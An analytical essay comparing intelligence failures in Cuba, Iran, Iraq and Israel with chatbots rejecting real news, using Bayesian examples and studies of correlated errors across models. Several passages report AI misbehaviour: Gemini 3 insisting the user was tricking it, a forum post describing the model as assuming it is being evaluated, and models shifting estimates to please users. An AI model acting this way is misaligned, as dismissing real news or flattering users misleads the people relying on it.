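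## Inquiries into Cuba 1962, Iran 1978, Iraq 2002 and 7 October 2023

The failure of 1973 might have owed more to one stubborn general, Eli Zeira, than to a common way of reasoning. But official investigators have examined other failures in which he played no part, three of them by American agencies assessing very different countries. Before the crises in Cuba, Iran and Gaza, analysts expected continued restraint or stability, but in Iraq they expected weapons that did not exist.

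### Soviet missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships brought rapidly growing quantities of arms to Cuba, where Fidel Castro had taken power three years earlier. In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a special estimate dated 19 September, the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Moscow wanted to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. They thought the Soviet Union might be tempted to add light bombers or submarines. Medium-range missiles in Cuba would also give it a considerable military advantage, they wrote, but deploying them would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

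The agencies knew that their judgement depended on Soviet policy staying the same. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, a cable in the correspondence of CIA director John McCone, summarised the estimate as finding missiles unlikely "unless there is a radical change in Soviet policy not presently indicated", but the policy had already changed months earlier.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimate, explained in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) why it had seemed sound. Soviet leaders had acted cautiously in earlier Cold War crises, and they must have known how angry Americans were about a Communist government in Cuba. The pattern of Soviet foreign policy strongly suggested to the analysts that Moscow would not take so great a risk there.

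They had little direct evidence against this pattern. In the six months before 14 October, the CIA received more than a thousand reports from people in Cuba. Its inspector general later found eight that could be related to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. A refugee's report of a missile was weak evidence because aerial photographs had repeatedly shown similar reports to be false.

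Distrust of such reports was reasonable, but the CIA made it hard to correct by banning items about possible missiles from its regular bulletins. An internal CIA review, published by the National Security Archive, concluded that the ban prolonged the scepticism "until the eleventh hour", and that such an item might otherwise have appeared in the bulletins in the last days of September. The review also stated that there had been "no valid reports" of an offensive build-up when the agencies discussed the estimate. McCone, who had suspected all along that missiles were coming, underlined those words and put a question mark in the margin.

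### Kent's defence

By early October the CIA had the first specific reports from the ground and a photograph of a Soviet ship carrying crated bombers, but Kent's board had not revised the estimate. Kent explains that the board reopened an estimate only if the subject was important and the new evidence was firm and pointed to a significant departure from the old view. Otherwise it would have been revising its papers almost daily. Officials still received the new reports through the daily bulletins. Kent thought the reports justified only softening the phrase "highly unlikely" and flagging a possible danger.

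This is a fair assessment of the reports' value in early October, but the rule has a drawback that Kent does not discuss. Several weak reports can together justify a large revision. An office that waits for firm evidence will leave its old estimate in force while evidence builds up, and readers will not know that the drafters would now write a milder one.

Kent's best-known explanation is that the analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had misjudged how the United States would react, and two weeks after the missiles were discovered he agreed to withdraw them. Kent saw this as a kind of belated validation, because his analysts had judged the American mood correctly.

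But the estimate was supposed to predict what Moscow would do, whether or not it was wise. Its drafters assumed that Soviet leaders saw the risks as they did. Kent himself suggests that Khrushchev may have thought American resolve was weakening, because the United States had accepted setbacks in Berlin, in Laos and at the Bay of Pigs, where Castro's forces defeated an invasion by American-backed exiles. An analyst who had considered how those events looked from Moscow might still not have predicted the missile deployment, but would have had less reason to call it highly unlikely. American analysts made much the same assumption about Sadat eleven years later.

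Kent regarded thinking like the enemy as the first rule of intelligence work and had no patience with critics who told him to do it. He recalled an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staffed partly by former Communists. Its staff soon produced impeccably Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. Kent also rejected worst-case estimates because he thought readers would either tire of them or be frightened into bad decisions.

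Kent was less convincing about his own office. In his article, he describes how a valuable report can be discredited because its first readers did not believe it, then says he is sure nothing like this happened with Cuba. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a reassessment published by the CIA, Smith (2007) credits Kent with identifying many of the traps that new analysts learn about, but concludes that being aware of them is not enough.

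### The Shah's survival

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had been on the throne since 1941 and was a close American ally. Two years before he went into exile, a State Department intelligence report released by the National Security Archive predicted that Iran would remain stable until at least the mid-1980s. In November 1977 the CIA wrote in a weekly publication that he had an excellent chance of ruling into the next decade. Protests spread in 1978, but that August the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even "prerevolutionary" situation, according to Open Briefing's *Why the United States Was Caught Off Guard on Iran*. The following month the Defense Intelligence Agency expected him to stay actively in power for ten more years. He left the country in January 1979.

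The fullest account of this failure is a study that the CIA commissioned from John Devlin and the political scientist Robert Jervis. For *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (1979), Devlin and Jervis read what the agency's analysts had received and written up to early November 1978. They found that the analysts started out believing that the Shah was strong and his opponents weak and divided. Almost everyone in the US government and most outside observers believed the same. The belief was quite reasonable, because the Shah had survived earlier unrest, his reforms appeared to have worked, and his army was loyal and remained so until he was close to leaving.

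Two further beliefs supported it. Analysts expected the Shah to use force if matters became serious, and they expected the opposition to split. Devlin and Jervis point out that almost no event short of the regime's collapse could have disproved either belief. A united opposition might still split later, and the Shah might let one demonstration pass but crush the next. Analysts even inferred from his restraint that the situation could not be very serious, so growing protests did little to weaken their confidence.

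The two beliefs were also hard to reconcile. A crackdown would probably unite the opposition, and the longer the Shah waited for his opponents to quarrel, the more force he would need. No CIA paper worked through this problem.

The Shah himself had also changed. People used to a forceful autocrat often found him depressed and uncertain when they met him in 1978. He said that his commitment to political liberalisation ruled out extensive repression, and Washington was urging him to keep that commitment. A memorandum from the CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran, in Senior Review Panel Report on Intelligence Judgments* (1984) adds that he was in poor physical health, and notes that there was no medical analysis of him even though so much depended on him. Analysts had considered what would happen if he died, but not what would happen if he lost his nerve.

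Iranian society had changed too. Oil money had brought inflation, crowded cities and a growing gap between rich and poor, and a slowdown from mid-1977 put people out of work. CIA analysts thought the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini appealed to Iranians mainly because modernisation was weakening Islam. Devlin and Jervis found that he had also attacked the Shah for favouring the rich and serving foreigners, which won him supporters who disagreed with him about religion. The analysts did not know what he said in the recordings circulating in Iran.

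US consulates in Iran were generally more pessimistic than the embassy in Tehran, and Devlin and Jervis suggest that this may be because consular staff dealt every day with people outside the elite. The embassy told Washington that it did not share the alarm of its consul in Tabriz. Outside the government, those who thought the Shah might fall were mostly people who disliked him, so analysts could easily dismiss their warnings as wishful thinking. The 1984 memorandum also blames long-standing ties with SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, for influencing what American intelligence believed.

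### How the Iran estimate changed between drafts

In 1978 the agencies drafted but never issued a National Intelligence Estimate titled *Iran: Continuity Through 1985*. Devlin and Jervis compared two drafts of one paragraph. In the 21 July draft, "all significant elements" of the power structure supported the Shah, "sometimes without great enthusiasm". In the 6 September draft, written after weeks of riots and a change of prime minister, "most significant elements" supported him, "often without great enthusiasm". This is a clear case of under-updating, because the drafters changed only a few words, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

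The format of the daily reports made the problem worse. Most items were short and tied to the latest event, so readers saw pessimistic implications one at a time and nobody added them up. Throughout the period, the CIA produced no paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown. On 12 September, the State Department's intelligence bureau asked for a short-term assessment. The draft, finished at the end of the month after a lull in the protests, concluded that the Shah was no longer in immediate danger, but that it was doubtful he would last another 18 to 24 months. In the same week, a CIA team told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he would "probably meet the challenge".

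According to UPI's *Pointing the Finger* (1979), a House of Representatives subcommittee report in January 1979 blamed the failure on policymakers as well as the agencies, because the administration was so set in its view of the Shah that it had little interest in news of his opponents. One analyst told the subcommittee, "Until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran." The report's notes, reproduced in the Center for Israel Education's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978*, record that one official bulletin described growing restiveness as early as 14 January 1978. Two weeks later it described the Shah's Islamic opponents as being in their strongest position since 1963. The agencies had therefore reported the unrest without concluding that it might bring him down.

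*Policy Perception and Misperception* goes further than the subcommittee and argues that policy failed more than intelligence did. Devlin and Jervis found no evidence that analysts distorted their judgements to suit policy, but they could not rule out a subtler influence, since an analyst who sees no alternative to supporting a ruler has less reason to ask whether that ruler will stay in power.

They also distinguish three meanings of "intelligence failure". The agency failed in the first sense because it did not foresee what happened, and in the second because it held scattered evidence of the Shah's weakness and did not recognise it. The third sense is handling the evidence less well than readers were entitled to expect. They consider this harder to judge and decline to give a short answer. They doubt that anyone with the agency's information could have seen how dangerous the situation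 was much before September, but better methods would have improved the chances of seeing it before November.

The most relevant method they recommend is making explicit predictions. Evidence against the prevailing view of Iran arrived in small pieces over many months. An analyst who has written down what should not happen if the Shah is strong is more likely to notice when it happens, even if each step is only slightly worse than the last.

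### Iraq's missing weapons

The national estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for them, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by the mid-1990s. Analysts had therefore failed for about a decade to notice that a threat had ended.

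Their belief had even better support than the belief in the Shah. Saddam Hussein's government had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear programme much more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law defected and it was forced to admit more. Analysts had learned from this that a lack of evidence could mean successful concealment. After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies received much less new information.

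This experience made it easy to dismiss innocent explanations for evidence. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, the CIA judged that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought that the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets. An informant codenamed Curveball made up the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim rested largely on his account, and American intelligence officers had not been able to question him.

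Analysts made a subtler mistake with satellite images. They saw more tanker trucks of a suspicious type at suspected chemical sites and inferred that Iraq was moving weapons. The presidential commission that later investigated found that the United States had also been photographing those sites more often. More pictures would have shown more trucks even if nothing had changed on the ground. Because the analysts had not asked how the images were collected, they treated the increase as much stronger evidence than it was.

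The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. It described a "group think" in which analysts, collectors and managers presumed that Iraq had active programmes and played down signs that it did not. It also criticised "layering", or building one estimate on an earlier one without carrying its uncertainty forward. A judgement that was 70% likely could be treated as fact in the next estimate, making that estimate seem more certain than it was.

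The presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb concluded in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It said analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by assuming that Iraq was armed unless evidence showed it had disarmed. Iraq's record of lying made that standard hard to meet.

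Both bodies found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. Rovner (2012) disagrees and attributes the flawed estimates to a collapse in relations between the agencies and policymakers, whose pressure turned worst-case scenarios into firm judgements. The two explanations are partly compatible. The belief that Iraq had weapons predated the government that went to war over it, and foreign services that opposed the invasion largely shared it, so pressure cannot have created it. Pressure could better explain why the estimate was so confident and why nobody reopened it when UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and found almost nothing.

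In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), Jervis criticizes the official investigators nearly as much as the analysts. He argues that their investigations were marred by political bias and hindsight and neglected comparisons with other cases. He also doubts that better analysis would have produced the right answer. Given Iraq's record and Saddam's evasions, a careful analyst in 2002 would probably still have thought that Saddam had some weapons, but with much less certainty. If Jervis is right, sometimes the only remedy for an outdated assumption is to hold it less confidently, because the evidence needed to replace it does not exist yet.

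### The attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began, Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas was deterred after an eleven-day war in May 2021 and now preferred governing to fighting. Permits for Gazans to work in Israel and money from Qatar gave Hamas reasons to keep the peace.

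Its behaviour seemed to confirm this. Hamas stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. An organisation that had lost interest in war would show such restraint, but so would one saving its strength for a larger attack. Israeli troops later captured minutes of Hamas meetings that support the second explanation. Hamas's restraint was therefore weaker evidence than Israeli officers supposed, much like the Shah's restraint in Iran.

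Israel also had the plan more than a year before the attack, when its intelligence services obtained a Hamas document of about 40 pages that they called "Jericho Wall". It described a barrage of rockets, drones to disable the cameras and remote-controlled guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by motorcycle, by paraglider and on foot. Officers considered it an aspiration beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit reported that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely matched the document. A colonel responsible for Gaza called the scenario imaginary. The analyst objected and reminded colleagues that Israel had dismissed a seemingly imaginary scenario fifty years earlier.

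The officers of 2023 had studied the 1973 failure throughout their careers, but that knowledge did not protect the service. They could tell themselves that they were not repeating the failure, because the old conception had concerned Egypt's air power and the new one concerned Hamas's intentions.

The night before the attack, Hamas operatives activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Senior Israeli officers, including the chief of staff, discussed this and other signs in the early hours. Similar activations had happened before without an attack, and the signs could also have meant an exercise or a precaution. The officers decided to gather more information, and the attack began at about half past six that morning.

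The army published the main results of its own inquiries in February 2025. It had planned for raids by a few dozen gunmen at up to eight points on the border, but about 5,000 people crossed at dozens of places. The army acknowledged that it had misread Hamas for years and had failed to protect civilians. In March 2025 the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported that it had received versions of the attack plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not made either one a scenario to prepare for. It also pointed to the government's policy of buying quiet. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman found several of the army's inquiries inadequate and stressed that the failure had occurred despite exceptionally good information.

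These inquiries have less authority than the Agranat Commission, because each service examined itself and none could question ministers. Under Israeli law, the president of the Supreme Court appoints the members of a state commission of inquiry. Benjamin Netanyahu's government declined to set one up and in November 2025 chose an investigation whose terms ministers would define. In December, parliament gave preliminary approval to a bill that would let politicians select the members. No state commission existed at the end of 2025, more than two years after the attack, whereas the Agranat Commission issued its first report within six months of the 1973 war.

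### What hindsight adds

All the investigators knew the outcome of the events they reviewed. According to a chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, people absorb news of an outcome into what they already know so quickly that they can no longer reconstruct what they thought before. Reviewers of a failure therefore tend to find it more foreseeable than it was, while analysts tend to remember their own estimates as more accurate than they were. This bias probably makes Kent's account too favourable to his estimate and his critics' accounts too harsh.

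Devlin and Jervis describe another distortion. A reviewer knows which reports were important and reads them side by side in a sensible order, whereas the analyst received them in fragments, often late, among many others, and with a deadline the same afternoon. The significance of the eight Cuban reports is easier to see when they are listed on their own than when they are mixed in with a thousand others.

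Knowing the outcome also makes the people who were right look wiser than they may have been. An annex to the Iran study reprints an argument from Jervis's earlier work on perception. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, became famous for recognising Hitler's aims early, but he formed his view when Hitler had been in power for only a few months and then interpreted each ambiguous event to fit it, just as the appeasers did with their own view. Jervis suggests that people who are wrong may look stubborn mainly because they meet more evidence against their views. In the Iranian case, those who took the protests seriously had generally thought the Shah weak for years, and Devlin and Jervis suspect that many of them had predicted his fall before.

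Studying only failures creates a selection problem, separate from hindsight. Suppose an intelligence service issues 100 estimates that a government will survive the year. It discounts contrary reports in every case, and five of the governments fall. Investigators examine those five cases and find a firm belief and discounted reports each time. They would have found the same in the other 95, where discounting the reports was correct. The five inquiries can explain how the errors happened, but they cannot show that a service more willing to believe such reports would make fewer errors overall. The same caution applies to the published conversations in which chatbots denied the news.

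Devlin and Jervis asked the CIA to study its successes and false alarms as well as its failures. They noted that its Iran analysts had got some things right, such as giving little weight to the Communist Tudeh party. They warned that studying only failures may make complacency seem like the usual error simply because it is the one that gets investigated.

### The record of ordinary estimates

*Assessing Estimative Accuracy* likewise argues that it is unfair to judge intelligence by a handful of well-known failures, and that accuracy can be measured more broadly. Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy and one of the first to try, recounts in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that he set out to count the right and wrong judgements but gave up. There were some 25,000, many of them conditional or hedged with words such as "probably". Some predictions may also have failed because the United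 States acted on them.

The agencies did carry out a looser review, writing about 150 "validity studies" between 1955 and 1962 that compared earlier estimates with later events. *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (Marchio, 2016) found that most of these studies judged the estimates' main conclusions to be accurate. For example, an estimate on Spain had correctly held to the standing view that Franco would keep power despite growing unrest. The agencies were grading their own work without fixed criteria, so the verdicts may be generous. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), an article about Kent's office, calls its forecasting record "decidedly mixed".

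A 1958 review of more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union found that most of their hundreds of judgements were sound, but that three mistakes were "truly serious". The agencies had not foreseen the changes in Soviet policy after Stalin's death and were slow to recognise them afterwards. They had also missed the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955 and the uprisings in Eastern Europe in 1956. The reviewer traced the most important errors to "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur". These findings are better evidence of a general tendency than any single inquiry, because they came from people who were criticising their own work and had reason to be lenient, and because the estimates were not chosen for having failed.

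The tendency to expect continuity was not universal. An estimate on Algeria gave a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement within a year, but the war went on. The analysts were wrong partly because they overestimated France's willingness to face the situation.

More recent research has measured the accuracy of intelligence forecasts. In work published in 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 strategic forecasts by Canadian government analysts. According to a summary in Policy Options, most forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and events given a probability of, say, 75% happened about 75% of the time. The remaining errors arose mainly because analysts expressed more doubt than their record justified. Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts and found much the same among the 2,013 whose wording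 the researchers could convert into probabilities. MITRE, an American research organisation, also found reasonable calibration in ten published intelligence products, including the main judgements of two US national estimates.

Mandel and Barnes found no support for the idea that the Canadian analysts did well because their topics were easy, as might have been the case if they were just predicting that things would stay the same. Forecasts that the reports presented as key judgements were as accurate as the rest.

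This is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence analysts are generally poor forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about how well they forecast regime change. If 20 of 2,000 forecasts concerned a real break with the past and analysts got all 20 wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible, but they point to different remedies. The Iraq estimate was overconfident, while the average Canadian forecast was not confident enough, so telling analysts to be more uncertain about everything would have made many good forecasts worse.

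## How far the same reasoning error explains both

An intelligence officer who mistook an invasion force for an exercise and a chatbot that mistook real news for a test seem to have made the same error. Bayes' theorem offers a way to check whether they did, because it separates the belief someone starts with from the weight they give to each new report. Further evidence affects an error in the starting belief very differently from an error in the weighting.

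### A report that an official has left office

In odds form, with the bar meaning "given", the theorem is:

P(change | report) / P(no change | report) = [P(change) / P(no change)] × [P(report | change) / P(report | no change)]

Suppose that a certain kind of official has a 2% chance of leaving office in any month, and that a model's data are 15 months old. The chance that the official in the data is still in office is 0.98^15, or about 74%. The model should therefore put the chance that the official has left at 26% before it reads anything. It then reads a report that the official has left, and such a report is 50 times more likely if the official has left than if not.

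1. The prior odds are 0.26 / 0.74, or about 0.35.
2. Multiplying by 50 gives posterior odds of about 17.7.
3. Odds of 17.7 to 1 are a probability of about 95%.

A model that ignores the 15 months might start from 0.1%. The same report raises its odds from 0.001 to 0.05, or a probability of about 5%. Both models give the report the same weight, so the whole difference comes from the prior. At 2% a month, a prior of 0.1% would be about right if the model's information were a day and a half old.

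Under-updating makes this worse. Imran and colleagues found that small base models updated less than half as much as their own likelihoods implied. At the best slope they list, 0.48, a report with a likelihood ratio of 50 has the effect of one with a ratio of about 6.5. The first model would then reach only 70%, and the second would stay below 1%.

### When every report also fits a test

A model with a frozen prior corrects its estimate if independent reports keep arriving. A second report raises that estimate from 5% to 71%, and a third raises it to 99%. Three websites that copy one news agency count as only one report.

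Recovery fails if the model considers another explanation that fits the reports equally well. Suppose it gives a 1% prior to being in a test with invented news and 0.1% to a real departure, and that each report is as likely in a test as after a departure. Every report then makes "nothing has happened" less credible, but the test stays ten times as likely as the departure. However many reports arrive, belief in the departure can't pass this limit:

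P(change) / [P(change) + P(test)] = 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

| Independent reports | Departure, prior adjusted for time | Departure, frozen prior | Departure, frozen prior and possible test | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 71% | 8.8% | 88% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99% | 9.1% | 91% |

In formal terms, this is explaining away. The model responds to the evidence but assigns most of the probability to the possibility of a test, so three good reports of a real event leave it 91% sure of something false.

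The physicist E. T. Jaynes described this effect in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. In a telepathy experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed 37,100 cards and got 9,410 right, when chance would give about 7,420. If chance and telepathy were the only explanations, telepathy would be practically certain. But careless records, a hidden mirror, unreported bad days or fraud could also have produced the published figures, and Jaynes thought each of these more likely than telepathy to begin with. A higher score would only have strengthened his belief in deception. He concluded that people who reason consistently can still disbelieve someone who is telling the truth.

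There are two ways past the limit. One is to start with a better prior. If the model accounts for the 15 months and starts from 26%, the same 1% suspicion of a test limits belief to 96%. The other is to find evidence that is much more likely after a real departure than in a test. A single item 20 times as likely would raise belief from 9% to 67%, which no number of ambiguous reports could do.

Jaynes needed evidence of this kind himself. He and a colleague had developed a signal analysis method that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, but other researchers did not believe them at first. They won acceptance by giving away their programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

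### The exercise on the Suez Canal

Much of the evidence before the 1973 war was ambiguous in this sense. In a May 1973 estimate, which the CIA quotes in its history, the agencies judged Sadat's threats "consistent with both" preparations for war and pressure for a settlement. CIA's *Post-Mortem on Middle East War* (1973), a set of memoranda from the weeks after the attack, records that American analysts saw the activity of late September as "essentially carbon copies" of earlier exercises and mobilisations. If an exercise was initially ten times more likely than an attack, even a hundred such ambiguous reports would have left the chance of an attack at about 9%.

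Some reports were harder to explain as an exercise. According to WMRA (2013), an American public radio station, the CIA conceded in an assessment just before the attack that the Egyptian exercise might be larger and more realistic than previous ones, but it saw no preparations for an offensive. One of the October memoranda therefore instructed the investigators to find out how the exercise differed from earlier ones and why analysts had discounted the differences.

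The departure of the Soviet families was even stronger evidence. Zeira called it "the most problematic and serious" sign, according to Israel Hayom, but added that he did not see Egypt and Syria attacking. If such an evacuation was 20 times as likely before a war as during an exercise, it should have raised the chance of an attack from 9% to 67%. Moscow might instead have quarrelled with its allies, but a quarrel that serious was unlikely to break out that week. An analyst who uses a quarrel to reconcile the evacuation with an exercise therefore has to treat the exercise as less likely.

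Military Intelligence also made too little allowance for time. Suppose a government has a 1% chance each month of abandoning a doctrine like Egypt's. Over the 22 months from the end of 1971 to October 1973, that comes to about a 20% chance. This is the probability that the main argument against an attack no longer held. It differs from the probability of an attack that week, because a government can change its doctrine and still wait.

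The listening devices in Egypt could in principle have shown whether Egypt was conducting an exercise or preparing to attack. In May 1973, Israel Hayom reports, they had helped to show that an Egyptian exercise was only that. Zeira maintains that the devices were on for more than nine hours between Thursday night and Friday morning, the day before the war, and picked up nothing of value, while others say they were turned on only for a technical check. Even if Zeira is right, the silence was weak evidence that no attack was coming. The historian Yigal Kipnis argues that Egypt sent the order to switch from exercise to attack in hand-delivered envelopes, so the lines would have been quiet either way.

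### Gemini 3 and the user's trick

Gemini 3's assumption that it was still 2024 was less justified, because a model trained on data through 2024 will almost never be used that year. But Karpathy wrote in a post, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

A user playing a trick will supply fake articles and images, so more of them could not show Gemini 3 whether it was being tricked or the year really was 2025. Search results did show this, and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* also reports that the model accepted the date once it had live information.

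| | Israel, October 1973 | Gemini 3, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated belief | Egypt will not fight without long-range air power | The year is 2024 |
| Source of the belief | Documents from a well-placed agent | Training data that ended in 2024 |
| Ambiguous evidence | Troops and equipment near the canal | Articles and images from the user |
| Explanation that fitted it | An exercise | A trick |
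| Evidence that fitted badly | The departure of Soviet families | Results from the model's own search |
| Response | The estimate stayed low until Marwan's last warning | The model accepted the date and apologised |

If Gemini had suspected a simulated world, as it did in the traces of February 2026, instead of a dishonest user, search would not have helped. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model often assumes it is being tested when it is not. The model could also reproduce a marker that a benchmark's creators put in their files so that developers can exclude them from training data. The post infers that Google probably trained the model on benchmark material. A model that has read many test questions may have some reason to expect another, though the marker alone does not show that such training caused the suspicion.

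A chatbot often doesn't need to decide whether it is being tested. Answering as though fictional news were real usually does little harm, because nobody will act on the answer, but treating real news as fiction can mislead a user. Israel's generals had a harder choice, since mobilising in response to an exercise was expensive and made the next warning less persuasive.

### Cases that fit less well

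The account fits some of the other intelligence failures, such as Iraq. When UN inspectors there found almost nothing, analysts could attribute this to concealment as easily as to disarmament, so the empty sites did little to change their view. The account fits the Cuba estimate less well, because few good reports of missiles had arrived when it was written.

The same error also explains only part of what ChatGPT did on 3 January 2026. The chatbot had probably not searched, so it had no news reports to explain away. The cutoff that CJR reports was about 15 months earlier, as in the worked example, but long-serving autocrats probably leave office at a rate well under 2% a month. At 0.5% a month, the chance that Maduro had left office by any route was about 7%, and capture by foreign troops was much less likely. A low prior was therefore reasonable, but "That didn't happen" expressed near-certainty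 about a period for which the model had no data.

Maduro's case also shows a weakness in the arithmetic. Forecasters can estimate a monthly rate from a long record of similar officials leaving office, but they have no such record for captures by foreign troops. Regime change may also alter the rate.

In Suzgun and colleagues' audit of news answers, chatbots overrode the evidence in about 8% of their errors. If that figure is typical, the error chatbots share with the analysts of 1973 explains few of the chatbots' mistakes about the news.

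### When discounting is correct

A surprising report deserves little weight if its source would often publish it even if it were false. Suppose an anonymous post saying that the official has left is only twice as likely to appear if the departure is real as if it isn't. The post raises the probability of a departure from 26% to 41%, which is a reason to look further but not to announce a departure. If the model's information is only two days old, the same post leaves the probability at about 0.3%, so it is sensible to ignore it.

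Hoaxes also spread around real events. *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* (Dirga, 2026), an Australian fact-check, rates the viral images "False", although US forces had captured Maduro. Such pictures would circulate after a real capture and might also circulate after an invented one, so they are weak evidence of a capture. Exposing one as a fake removes the little support it gave but is no reason to think that the capture did not happen, so an advisor that concludes a story is false because a photograph is forged makes a new mistake.

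False alarms also justify some discounting. The CIA's history says that Sadat had "cried wolf" many times in two years, and that it was reasonable, given the facts, to think he was bargaining. If warnings of a certain kind precede 90% of attacks but also appear in 30% of quiet months, the likelihood ratio is only 3. But this lower ratio should apply only to warnings of that kind, so repeated threats and troop movements gave analysts grounds to discount more of the same, but not a sudden evacuation.

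A careful reasoner will sometimes reject a true report, so one wrong denial does not prove that a chatbot reasons badly. Jaynes gives meteorites as an example of doubt that was reasonable but wrong. In the late eighteenth century, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as folklore, because few had seen one and the idea seemed to contradict mechanics. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine.

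### Careers, secrecy and rank

Because Bayes' theorem describes a single reasoner and an intelligence service has many, a calculation about priors does not explain why the review of 5 October 1973 called war improbable when most of the senior specialists thought it likely. Officers who contradicted their superiors risked a reprimand, and Zeira had gained standing by predicting in May that there would be no war.

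Only a handful of people knew that the listening devices existed, so nobody else could check whether they were on. The ministers and generals who knew about the devices asked only what they had picked up. When the Agranat Commission asked Zeira why he had not consulted the chief of staff about using them, he replied that it was not in his nature to "delegate authority upward". Israeli confidence also influenced Washington. WMRA quotes a speaker at a 2013 conference on the war who said that the vigour of Israel's replies to American queries had "a tremendous effect" on the CIA's assessments.

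A language model has no career, rank or clearance to protect, but its training may create a roughly similar pressure. A model that learns to please users can shift an estimate towards what they want, as the hospital-merger experiment showed. However, an investigator can examine a model far more thoroughly than they can examine a general. Nobody can rerun October 1973 without the Soviet evacuation, but a researcher can remove one report from a model's input, change the date, repeat the question a thousand times and measure how much each change affects the answer.

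### Shared errors between models

Users who doubt one chatbot often ask another. This helps only if the second tends to make different mistakes, but recent studies suggest that models often make the same ones.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The measure probably exaggerates the overlap because it subtracts the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast, so two forecasters who always say 50% have identical errors whatever their reasons. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to the Metaculus community after ChatGPT's release, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

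Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He converted the average correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. Human annotators on three data sets were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people also shared errors, though less. Part of their advantage may come from the method, because the majority view of human annotators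 defined the correct answer.

Choosing models from different companies may help less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

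If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. This joint rate rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs across families, among 15 open-weight models, when they read the models' judgements from their internal states. The measured joint rate was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another method of reading the internal states, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A more accurate second model is therefore likely to help more than one that is merely different.

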